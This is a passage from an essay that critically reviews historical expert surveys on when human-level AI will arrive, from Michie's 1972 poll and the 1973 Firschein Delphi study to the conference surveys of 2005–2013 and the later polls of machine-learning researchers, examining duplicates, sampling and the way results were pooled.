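These dates are rounded. The article omits the exact medians and quartiles, as well as the panel's estimates of commercial dates. Readers therefore can't tell whether nearly all the experts expected a talking typewriter in the mid-1980s or half of them expected it much later, nor how far the answers moved between rounds.

The workshop's second opinion on the same products gives only limited support to the Delphi dates. The same four people had drawn up the list of products, and Firschein and Fischler were both former chairmen of the chapter that hosted the workshop. If a description made a product sound easy, it would have done so for both groups.

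Firschein and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the panel. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, which few experts could spare. Some disagreed with the approach but didn't think it worth the effort to revise the questionnaire, and answered half-heartedly. Panellists also rated their own expertise, but experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves. Most ratings ended up around "moderately expert", so the best-informed answers lost the extra weight they were meant to get. The authors tried to correct for this with a calibration technique from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California.

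Rob Kling, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, published a "cautionary note" on the study in the October 1973 SIGART Newsletter. Kling called it the first comprehensive study of AI's possible impacts and thought it deserved to be taken seriously. But he objected that the panel consisted of technologists, who might know little about how a product would affect society, and that some of the effects they had to judge were too abstract. "Greater opportunity for censorship", for example, didn't specify who would censor whom. Kling suggested a second panel of people trained to assess social effects, and accepted that it would have cost more.

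Kling's objection concerned social effects, but it also applies to the commercial dates, because a machine may work long before customers buy it. Kling gave the example of a computer system for finding legal precedents, which already existed but cost about $50,000 a year, so only the larger law firms could afford it. An AI researcher had no special insight into when that price would fall.

### What happened to the products

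Some of the prototype dates were fairly accurate. Around 1980, General Motors built a robot system that used a camera to find parts on a moving conveyor belt and pick them up. This target was not very demanding, since Firschein and colleagues reported that a Hitachi robot could already do something similar. By the mid-1980s, a few years after the panel's date, some police forces were searching fingerprint files by computer, although reliable face recognition took decades longer. Surgeons in Utah implanted a permanent artificial heart in December 1982, earlier than the panel expected. But a large air compressor outside the body drove it, and the product description also covered livers and lungs.

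The panel's dates for machines that had to handle language or learn new tasks were much too early. Dictation software for continuous speech reached personal computers in 1997, but it made many more mistakes than a typist. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported a system that matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations, about thirty years after the panel's date. The game player was nearly forty years late. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero program mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, but it learned by playing millions of games against itself, not by being taught as a person would be. Nothing resembled the tutor until large language models appeared.

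The late dates are less independent than they look. Firschein and colleagues explained in IEEE Spectrum that the same difficulty with classifying patterns held back both the talking typewriter and the identification system, and that the tutor depended heavily on progress in understanding language. An expert who was too hopeful about language would have predicted both the tutor and the typewriter too early. Someone scoring the panel should therefore count the errors on these products as one or two large misjudgements that affected several answers.

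Firschein and colleagues warned of a tendency to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate what is possible in the longer term. The prototype dates for the tutor and the typewriter fit the first half of the warning. We can't use the published dates to test the second half, because none is later than the mid-1980s.

The panel's record is also weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. An expert could expect a talking typewriter by 1985 and still think, like the median respondent in Michie's poll, that a machine with an adult's general intelligence was fifty years away. The abstract of the 1973 paper describes machines as "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought, although Firschein and colleagues were about to publish a list of machines due within fifteen years.

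### One study in several publications

The results of the Delphi study appeared more than once. The IEEE Spectrum article refers readers for further details to a 1974 IEEE convention paper and a forthcoming report for the National Science Foundation, but it doesn't mention the 1973 IJCAI paper. The convention paper has the same title as the IJCAI paper but lists Tenenbaum first instead of Firschein.

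The conference paper and the magazine article report the same study, as their contents show. In 1973 Kling described a Delphi panel that had considered automatic diagnosis and a "personal biological model" for monitoring patients, and the magazine article, published nine months later, includes both products. Anyone who filed the publications by first author, year or venue could easily have counted the 41 experts two or three times.

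## How the 1972 poll was counted as two surveys

The dataset of AI predictions compiled for MIRI has one entry under Michie's name and another under "Firschein and Coles", two of the four people who wrote the 1973 conference paper. The second entry is almost certainly Michie's poll again, taken from a table on page 116 of that paper, though it looks like a separate survey that reached the same result.

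### The dataset and the correction

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter built the dataset by searching the online literature for predictions about AI. They collected 257 from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the timelines in 2012, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) summarised the results in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. To compare the predictions, the analysts reduced each one to a single median date.

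A search like this finds publications, and Michie's results appeared in two, with different authors, titles and venues. Michie drew the results as lines on a graph, while the conference paper put them in a table.

Nobody has explained exactly how the second entry got into the dataset. Muehlhauser, who went back to the original sources of many of the forecasts, reports that the compilers put much of the dataset together without access to primary sources. A compiler who had only a second-hand summary of the conference paper could have learned that it contained poll results on human-level AI without learning whose poll it was. But someone with the whole paper could have made the same mistake, because the paper is mainly about a study in which its authors questioned AI experts, and a hurried reader might well assume that any table of expert opinion came from that study.

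On 12 January 2015, Grace pointed out that the dataset's entry for Firschein and Coles "appears to be an accidental duplicate", and so counted eleven predictions from before 1980 besides Michie's, not twelve. The correction didn't help Grace's argument that Michie's respondents were not outliers, which a real second survey with a median of fifty years would have strongly supported.

### Comparing the poll with the table

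The conference paper contains both the table and the authors' own Delphi study, so there are three sets of results to keep apart.

| | Michie's poll in *Nature* | Table in the 1973 paper | Delphi study in the 1973 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Years until a computing system with adult human-level intelligence, and until three other developments | Years until computing systems with adult human-level intelligence | Dates for prototypes and commercial versions of particular products |
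| Answers | A few fixed choices, the last of them "more than fifty years" | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, 42% later | Dates that the experts could revise over three rounds |
| Timing | Poll in 1972, results in February 1973 | August 1973 | Project announced in October 1972, results in August 1973 |

The best evidence that the table is Michie's is that Firschein and colleagues mention his poll in their paper, as Grace noticed, so they knew his results when they wrote it. If they had also asked his question in a poll of their own, they would have had good reason to say so and compare the answers. Yet their abstract describes only a survey of the field, a list of hypothetical products and the Delphi study. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), a comment published two months after the conference, also describes the paper as a Delphi study of plausible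 applications.

A mention alone would not show that the two polls are the same, because people often cite someone else's poll and then print their own. But the wording of the question makes a separate poll very unlikely. Directly below the table, Muehlhauser quotes the target as "computing systems exhibiting intelligence at [the] adult human level". The caption to Michie's graph reads "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Two teams could easily have thought of the same question, but they would hardly have phrased it almost identically by chance.

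The table seems to come from Michie's published results, not from a second round of polling with his questionnaire, because Muehlhauser quotes the phrase used in the *Nature* caption. Michie's questionnaire did circulate, so another team could have reused it. But the form from Villa Serbelloni, as Powell quotes it, asked about intelligence "approximating that of adult humans", and a team that reused the form would probably have kept that phrase.

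The mention and the wording together make it practically certain that the table is a reprint. The other similarities are also what we would expect from a reprint, but each has another possible explanation.

Both sets of answers, for example, divide at twenty years and at fifty, with no division in between, which is an odd choice. But the scale on the Serbelloni form also ran to fifty years, so anyone who had borrowed the form would have ended up with similar categories.

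The distribution of answers is less conclusive evidence of a single poll than it looks. Suppose that Firschein and colleagues had polled a different sixty-seven people from the same community, and that the true shares in that community were the ones in the table. Each of their percentages would have differed from Michie's by six or seven points on average, and all three groups would have matched exactly only about one time in 160. An exact match would therefore be strong evidence of a single poll, but Michie published his numbers only as a graph, which can't be read exactly. If we count any result within two people of Michie's in each group as a match, two separate polls would match about one time in nine.

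The percentages also fit the 41 experts in the Delphi study about as well as they fit 67 respondents. If 11 of those experts had chosen 20 years or less, 13 had chosen 50 years and 17 had chosen more than 50, the table would have shown 27, 32 and 41 percent. The percentages therefore don't rule out the possibility that the table reported an extra question from the Delphi study.

The dates are the weakest evidence that the two surveys were the same poll. The conference took place in August 1973, six months after Michie's article appeared. That left time to copy his results, but a new poll could also have been presented there.

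AI Impacts (2015) printed the graph and the table side by side and concluded that the table "appears to be the same data". It kept that cautious wording when it last updated the page in December 2020. Muehlhauser identifies the table as Michie's without qualification. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Grace's post thanks Muehlhauser for suggesting the line of inquiry, and Muehlhauser's article refers readers to AI Impacts for the list of surveys. But both were examining an existing table rather than predicting the future, and anyone with the conference proceedings can check it.

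### The Delphi study is not a duplicate

The Delphi study by Firschein and colleagues was a real and separate survey, and it should stay in the record. Because it asked about particular products, it doesn't belong on a list of surveys about human-level AI, but someone compiling forecasts of those products should include it.

The opposite mistake is to credit the table to the Delphi panel. The answers came from Michie's respondents, some of whom worked only in fields close to AI, and there is no sign that they saw one another's views before answering. Crediting the panel would wrongly imply that a group of AI experts had discussed human-level AI over several rounds and still settled on a median of fifty years. Firschein and his co-authors made the same distinction between a poll and a Delphi study in IEEE Spectrum (1974).

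Powell discusses the conference paper when describing a course on machine intelligence that Michie proposed at Edinburgh some time between 1973 and 1984. It was the only preliminary reading Michie recommended for the part on social aspects. Powell calls it a systematic survey of researchers that "closely resembled" Michie's own 1972 survey. This description fits the Delphi study only broadly. Both asked AI researchers to date future developments and consider the effects on society, but Michie asked about a few general developments, whereas the Delphi panelists judged specific products and could change their answers.

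"Closely resembled" would be far too weak a description of the table, which reprints Michie's own results. Powell doesn't mention the table, so a reader of the article would naturally conclude that there were two similar surveys. That is true of the paper as a whole but not of its figures for human-level AI. The table also matters for Powell's argument, which takes Michie's recommendation of the paper as a sign that he was still committed to forecasting and to putting numbers on social questions. It probably is, but Michie may have liked the paper because it included his own results.

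Muehlhauser instead uses the conference paper as a more readable printing of Michie's results. This is sensible because, although the paper adds no new respondents, its table gives percentages that a reader could only estimate from Michie's graph. The table's accuracy depends on where Firschein and colleagues got the numbers. If Michie sent them his figures, the table is more accurate than the graph. If they measured the lines in the *Nature* graph, the table contains their measuring errors as well as his rounding, which might be why the percentages don't quite fit a sample of sixty-seven people.

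### One entry for sixty-seven people

Deleting the duplicate leaves a second counting problem. The remaining entry for Michie's poll includes dozens of people's answers but counts as one prediction, the same as I. J. Good's personal guess from 1978.

The double counting matters because the main results of Armstrong and Sotala's analysis are counts of entries. Armstrong and colleagues report that over a third of the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This pattern held for experts, non-experts, and predictions that had already failed. The predicted dates also varied widely and showed no sign of converging. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

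Armstrong and colleagues concluded that predictions of this kind are probably unreliable, as they had expected on theoretical grounds. Research on expert judgement shows that experts do badly when they get no feedback, and people who predict when human-level AI will arrive don't learn how accurate they were until much later. The date is even harder to predict if AI depends on new insights as well as steady work. Armstrong and colleagues compared the problem to guessing when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

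Removing the duplicate barely changes these results. More than a third of the 95 predictions, so at least 32, fell in the 15-to-25-year range. If the compilers entered Michie's poll at its median of fifty years, both copies fell outside that range, and deleting one raises the share from 32 out of 95 (33.7%) to 32 out of 94 (34.0%). The standard deviations would change by a fraction of a year.

Counting Michie's respondents individually makes a bigger difference. Removing both entries for the poll leaves 93 predictions, and adding the sixty-seven respondents brings the total to 160. About 18 of the sixty-seven chose twenty years or less, but some of those may have chosen five or ten, so between 0 and 18 belong in the range. The share then falls to between 20% and 31%, and "over a third" is no longer true. This is only an illustration, because the dataset contains other surveys, including one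 from 2005, that would need the same treatment. But it shows that the headline figure depends much more on what counts as one prediction than on whether the duplicate stays in.

The effect is greatest for the early years, which have few other entries. Michie's poll made up two of the thirteen entries from before 1980, and is one of twelve, or 8%, once the duplicate is removed. But its sixty-seven respondents are 86% of the seventy-eight forecasters. Even if the other eleven had all expected human-level AI within twenty years, the median of the seventy-eight would still be fifty years. Counting entries therefore makes the poll look like one cautious exception among early forecasters, even though most of them were cautious and the rest were a few well-known individuals.

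Neither way of counting is right. Sixty-seven colleagues who had read the same papers provide less evidence than sixty-seven independent people would, though surely more than one person would. The two kinds of entry also measure different things, because public statements tend to be more optimistic, as Grace notes.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest in a footnote that experts who publish their predictions may differ from the mainstream of their field, and they describe Michie's poll as "a single datapoint" in favour of the idea. That count is correct, because the poll allows one comparison between the people who volunteered forecasts and a wider group. If they had relied on the dataset and cited Firschein and Coles as well, they would have seemed to have two datapoints.

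AI Impacts dealt with the problem by removing Michie's poll from its version of the dataset, along with duplicates and some entries that the compilers seemed to have sampled in a biased way. Its graph therefore shows only public statements. This makes the points easier to compare, but a reader who looks only at the graph will miss most of the people whose pre-1980 views are on record.

### Where the individual forecasts came from

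The forecasts by individuals are also less varied than they appear. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 on AI Impacts' graph and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were forecasts that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the mailing lists Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed topics such as the technological singularity. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

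Muehlhauser's article gives the number of other forecasts as 29, which can't be right. The three groups account for 46 of the 65 forecasts, which leaves 19. The 29 is probably a misprint. If it were correct, there would be 75 forecasts in all, and the three groups would make up only 61% of them.

Kruel interviewed a mixed group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But Kruel asked them all more or less the same questions within about two years, and Muehlhauser remarks that it is tempting to treat the interviews as a survey. Although the two exercises were similar, the dataset counted Michie's 67 respondents as one prediction (or two, with the duplicate) and Kruel's interviews as 23. If Kruel's questions were misleading in some way, they could have affected more than a third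 of the individual forecasts on the graph.

The futurists and Kruel's interviews are also connected to MIRI, which commissioned contractors to assemble the collection. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was one of the 1990s futurists and wrote frequently on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspects that many of the forecasts are in the collection because they were easy for these searchers to find. Searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set. Muehlhauser also found several forecasts that the search had missed, and expected further reading to turn up many more.

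The searchers found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three relied on the same kind of reasoning, extending the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the power of the human brain. A second survey from 1973 would have been a valuable addition. Without it, the dataset's evidence about what experts expected in those two decades consists of Michie's poll and these three forecasts.

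## The small conference surveys of 2005 to 2013

AI Impacts lists no surveys on human-level AI between Michie's poll and 2005, but nine from about the next eight years. These nine account for twelve of the list's twenty entries because Müller and Bostrom's survey has four. Most of the nine were small, and several survey organisers polled people at conferences they had helped to arrange.

Where the table gives three years, they are the median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance.

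| Survey | Who answered | What they had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to technology reports | Machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference participants (123 answers) | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | Median over 50 years away |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
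| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | AI that passes the Turing test | 2020, 2040, 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence, January 2011 | 35 conference participants | Machines that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028, 2050, 2150 |
| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 conference participants | Artificial general intelligence | Nearly half said before 2030 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 20 of 37 interviewees | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025, 2035, 2070 |
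| Hanson, from 2012 | About 10 AI experts | No date; progress in their own subfield over 20 years | Mostly a tenth of the way or less |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 answers from four groups | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2022, 2040, 2075 |

### Three polls without probabilities

William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the US National Science Foundation, asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" to estimate when 76 possible applications of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would arrive. A machine equivalent to the human brain came last, with a median date of 2085. Few of the contributors worked on AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. Their other answers suggest they thought engineers would have to understand the brain before they could match it, a view that tends to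 produce late dates. They expected a complete map of the brain's connections in 2050 and a way to describe beliefs and desires as computations in 2070. Bainbridge's wording also pointed them towards the brain.

AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006, fifty years after McCarthy's workshop there. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers never published the results. Müller, who had taken part, obtained them and published a selection with Bostrom. One question was about the earliest date at which machines could simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 23 chose a date within fifty years, 50 chose more than fifty years, and 50 chose "never".

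The wording probably made a large difference. On the same day, 110 people answered a question about when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. 46% said within fifty years, compared with 19% on the other question, and 14% said never. People might reasonably expect a delay between understanding how to build something and building it, which could explain later dates but not why so many more thought the first target impossible. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that some people took "every aspect" to include consciousness. He also thought many of the voters were students. The conference did include several dozen graduate students and postdocs, alongside some of the field's founders.

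Bruce Klein, a futurist, posted a single question online in 2007 and received 888 answers, more than all the other surveys of the period combined. Roughly half gave dates before 2050. The large sample is little help because nobody has established who the respondents were. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes them only as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, judged that AI optimists dominated the poll.

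### The AGI conferences, Oxford and Kruel's interviews

Ben Goertzel, a founder of the annual conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), surveyed participants at the 2009 meeting with two colleagues. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports answers from 21 people, including six doctoral students and a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would reach several milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school test, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI Impacts' list uses the Turing test date, so using the school test instead would have made the entry ten years earlier, and using Nobel-level research would have made it five years later.

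Even the Turing test was ambiguous. When respondents asked which version to consider, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might pass the shorter test with tricks. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* points out that this suggests the organisers meant a test of ordinary conversation, which is a lower standard than matching people at everything. The respondents also disagreed about which milestone would come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities.

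Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with those of AI@50 and Klein. The comparison with Klein is fair, but at AI@50 four out of five people thought AI would take more than fifty years or never arrive.

In 2011 Goertzel ran a shorter poll with the writer James Barrat. They emailed two questions to people who had registered for that year's AGI conference, and 60 of the more than 200 replied. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*.

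The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed, held the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011 for philosophers, cognitive scientists and people working on machine intelligence. The 35 survey respondents included eight from AI and robotics, eight from computer science and engineering, and six philosophers. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, but a quarter of the dates were 2040 or earlier and a quarter were 2080 or later. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". The sample was small and self-selected, and included visiting groups whose members probably held similar views.

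The Winter Intelligence questionnaire also included a question about whether IBM's Watson computer would beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in a match a month later. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won. One result can't show whether the group was well calibrated, but this one gives no sign that they overrated machines.

AI Impacts lists Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012 as a survey of 37 people, but according to its *Kruel AI Interviews*, only 20 of them gave a full set of numbers when asked about dates. Their median date for an even chance of AI was 2035, the earliest of the period. Kruel also set one of the easier targets. He left out social skills and manual work, allowed the machine's abilities to be uneven, and told people to assume favourable political and economic development.

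Instead of asking for dates, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half said 5 to 10 percent, and almost everyone else gave a lower figure. At 10 percent every twenty years, getting from the start to human level would take two centuries. AI Impacts sees some merit in this method, because experts know more about their field's past than about its future. But it assumes steady progress, and a field can speed up. Hanson's respondents may have been more pessimistic than other people, or the same experts might have said "2050" if he had asked for a date.

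### Four groups and 170 answers

Müller and Bostrom carried out the largest survey of the period whose respondents are known. They chose four groups that they expected to differ.

PT-AI consisted of people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group had attended the 2012 AGI conference or a companion meeting on the effects of AGI, both held in Oxford that December. EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 was a list of the hundred most cited living authors in AI, who were mostly senior and often American.

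| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Response rates were higher in the groups that knew the organisers better. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford meetings. They announced the poll in Oxford and sent it out about ten days later, while the Thessaloniki participants received it more than a year after their conference. Most of the Greek researchers and highly cited authors had probably never heard of either man.

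Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines*, considered TOP100 the only sample up to then made up of AI scientists who were selected by an objective criterion and were not mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI. He wanted somebody to repeat the survey every few years with the top 300 and a better response rate. He was right about the sampling frame, but a median based on 29 people is weak evidence.

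Some respondents also seem to have contradicted themselves. In the first question, about which research approaches might help produce high-level machine intelligence, about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" for the even-chance date. Unless many of the others left the date blank, more than twenty people gave a year for a machine they had just said no method would help build. They may have misread the option, or given a date because they were asked for one.

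### What the pooled median hides

The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. The pooled median for an even chance is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups' medians are 2048, 2050 and 2050. The average of the four medians, which counts each group equally, is 2047. The pooled figure therefore depends heavily on how many people in the AGI group answered.

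Rounding makes the median even more sensitive. Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed in 2011 that people typically rounded their dates to the decade. Suppose that 85 of 169 people answer "2040" and the other 84 "2050". The median is 2040, but if one person switches to 2050, the median moves ten years.

Pooling had a larger effect on a later question, about the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level. The medians were 90% in the AGI group, 60% in PT-AI, 55% in EETN and 50% in TOP100, the group of most cited researchers. The pooled median was 75%, and quoting it alone hides how much lower the medians were in three of the four groups.

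The published tables also combine the "never" answers from all four groups. If most of the 28 people who ticked "never" for the 90 percent date were philosophers from Thessaloniki, the PT-AI median of 2080 leaves out much of that group's scepticism.

Some secondary tables hide the difference between groups by mistake. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all four groups combined. The paper and the survey's results page on the PT-AI website both give 2024, 2050 and 2070. The wrong figures are still in AI Impacts' main list and also appear in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book. They make the most cited researchers seem to agree exactly with the AGI enthusiasts about the even-chance date, but the researchers' median was ten years later.

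Müller and Bostrom seem to have made a mistake of their own with Michie's graph. They list its five values for human-level intelligence as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent, which add up to only 62 percent. The values are more likely to be numbers of people. If so, about five of Michie's sixty-seven respondents left the question blank, which would help to explain the uncertainty over how many took part.

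### Organisers, attendees and questions in common

Two small circles organised most of these surveys. Goertzel helped run both AGI polls, and Klein was working at Goertzel's company Novamente when he ran his survey. Bostrom helped run the Winter Intelligence survey and the survey of four groups. Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on the first, also helped write the questions for the second. The two circles met in December 2012, when Bostrom and Müller hosted Goertzel's conference series in Oxford and polled the attendees.

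The best-documented overlap in attendance is between AGI-09 and Winter Intelligence. Müller and Bostrom call it significant but give no number. Attendance doesn't show how many people answered both surveys, because only 21 people answered at AGI-09 and about three-fifths of the people at Winter Intelligence did not return the form. Müller and Bostrom also state that some people belonged to more than one of their four groups. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson spoke at AI@50 and later gave Kruel an interview, but the published results don't show whether he voted at the conference.

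Other overlaps are likely but unconfirmed. AGI-09, AGI-11 and the 2012 AGI meeting belonged to one annual series, so some regulars probably answered two or three times. Kruel's interviewees included Pei Wang and Kristinn Thórisson, who had both edited proceedings of AGI conferences. Of the 27 interviewees whose predictions entered the MIRI dataset, AI Impacts classes 10 as AGI researchers. The AGI-09 survey was not anonymous, so its organisers could compare names with a later list, but outsiders can't check the Oxford surveys this way because respondents were anonymous unless they chose to give their names.

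The questions are also related. The Winter Intelligence form and the form for the four groups both asked for 10, 50 and 90 percent dates and offered the same five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe". Kruel's question copied the Winter Intelligence wording almost exactly. Both asked people to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress" and then began "by what year would you assign". Kruel mainly changed the target and added the assumption about politics and the economy. AGI-09 is the exception. Baum explains in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* that its organisers adapted their questionnaire from earlier studies of expert opinion, in particular one of climate scientists.

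These links matter most for the surveys that seem to agree best. In AI Impacts' original list from 2015, seven entries gave probabilities, and their median dates for a 50% chance of AI all fell between 2035 and 2050. Five of the seven came from surveys that Bostrom helped to run, and a sixth came from Kruel's survey, which used borrowed wording. The seventh was AGI-09, some of whose participants later took part in Winter Intelligence. Bainbridge and the AI@50 organisers had no documented part in either circle, and their respondents gave much later dates. But their surveys also used harder questions and didn't ask for probabilities, so the difference in dates may have little to do with who ran them.

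### Do people at AGI meetings expect it sooner?

AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers' forecasts to be biased toward early dates. People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to consider it worth working on, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Someone who expects it in 2150 also has less reason to attend a conference about building it. But AGI researchers work on the problem, so they may know more about it than anyone else.

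The four-group survey offers the best comparison, because everyone answered the same questions within about six months. The AGI group's 50 percent date was 8 to 10 years earlier than the other groups', and its 90 percent date was 5 to 28 years earlier. The 10 percent dates showed no clear difference, and the Greek researchers' median was two years earlier than the AGI group's. People at the AGI meetings were therefore no more likely than the others to think human-level AI might come very soon, but they were more confident that it would not take very long.

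The gap between any two of the groups could be partly chance. If the 29 people in TOP100 were a random sample from a population whose answers were spread like those at Winter Intelligence, there would be a 95% chance of their median falling between the early 2040s and the early 2070s. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the other three groups all gave later dates than the AGI group.

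Comparisons between separate surveys point the same way but are less reliable. AGI-09 and AGI-11 produced early dates, and so did Kruel's interviews, many of which were with people working on AGI. But Kruel asked about a fairly easy milestone, and the Turing test may be one too. The Winter Intelligence group met to discuss machine intelligence and overlapped with AGI-09, but its median was 2050, the same as that of the most cited authors. Interest in the subject doesn't seem to be enough to produce an early date.

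Selection can explain why a group gives early dates, but it doesn't show that the dates are wrong. The supposed optimists at AGI-09 were too cautious about when AI would pass third-grade tests. Their median was 2030, and language models could do it well before then. In 2025, researchers in San Diego reported that judges in five-minute Turing tests picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. This doesn't settle the AGI-09 forecast of 2040 for the Turing test, because respondents were supposed to imagine an hour-long test. Later surveyors largely avoided the problem of conference enthusiasts by polling everyone who had published at major machine-learning conferences.

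### Why different groups might agree

Apart from the AGI enthusiasts, the groups in the 2012–13 survey had few obvious reasons to favour early dates, and the philosophers had some reason to favour late ones. Yet the groups' medians were all within ten years of each other. This agreement suggests that enthusiasm alone did not produce the dates around 2040 and 2050, and that people with different sympathies may have reached similar conclusions because they were looking at the same real evidence.

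This reply is sound, but it is weaker for the philosophers than for the others. Some of the strongest sceptics, such as Dreyfus, refused to answer, and the medians exclude everyone who ticked "never". The philosophers whose answers counted were therefore probably less sceptical than their conference as a whole.

The surveys may also agree because their respondents relied on the same sources. Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, thought the consistency of the surveys was "probably mostly evidence that people talk to each other" and hear the same famous predictions. But she also counted it as some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have proved that surveys were inaccurate. This evidence is weak, though, because the surveys had so much in common, and respondents who had all borrowed the same mistaken date would also have agreed.

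Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had both published well-known forecasts that extended the trend in computing power, and Muehlhauser thinks these may have strongly influenced the experts' answers. But people who heard a famous forecast didn't always accept it. When Kurzweil told the AI@50 conference that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, many of the people there disagreed.

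He also suggests that people may settle on similar dates when they have no idea of the answer. If a technology has no clear path to it, a forecast of less than ten years feels hard to defend, and one of more than fifty feels overconfident. In 2012, the years 2040 and 2050 were 28 and 38 years away, well within that range. People with quite different sympathies could have chosen them without any shared evidence.

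If people agreed for good reasons, they should change their dates when one of those reasons turns out to be wrong. Muehlhauser sometimes changed another forecaster's mind about part of the argument, such as what to conclude from AI's past failures, but the person's overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that the reasons they had discussed had never determined the date, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

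## Repeated surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016

The newest expert forecast for something close to human-level AI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in the summer of 2025. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Katja Grace and changing teams of colleagues have run the longest series of surveys with a constant question, asking people who publish at large machine-learning conferences about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) since 2016.

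The surveys since 2016 share questions, some organisers and some respondents, so a new date might reflect new opinions, different people or different wording.

### Four surveys of conference authors

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey, ran a related survey in 2019 with five colleagues. The table compares it with Grace's three surveys.

| Year | Who received it | Answers | What they had to date | Even-chance date |
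|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences in 2018 | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two in 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | As in 2016 | 2060 |
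| 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2019 figures from *Forecasting AI Progress*, and the 2022 response rate from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The rest come from Grace and colleagues, who also recalculated the date from the 2022 survey, which was originally 2059.

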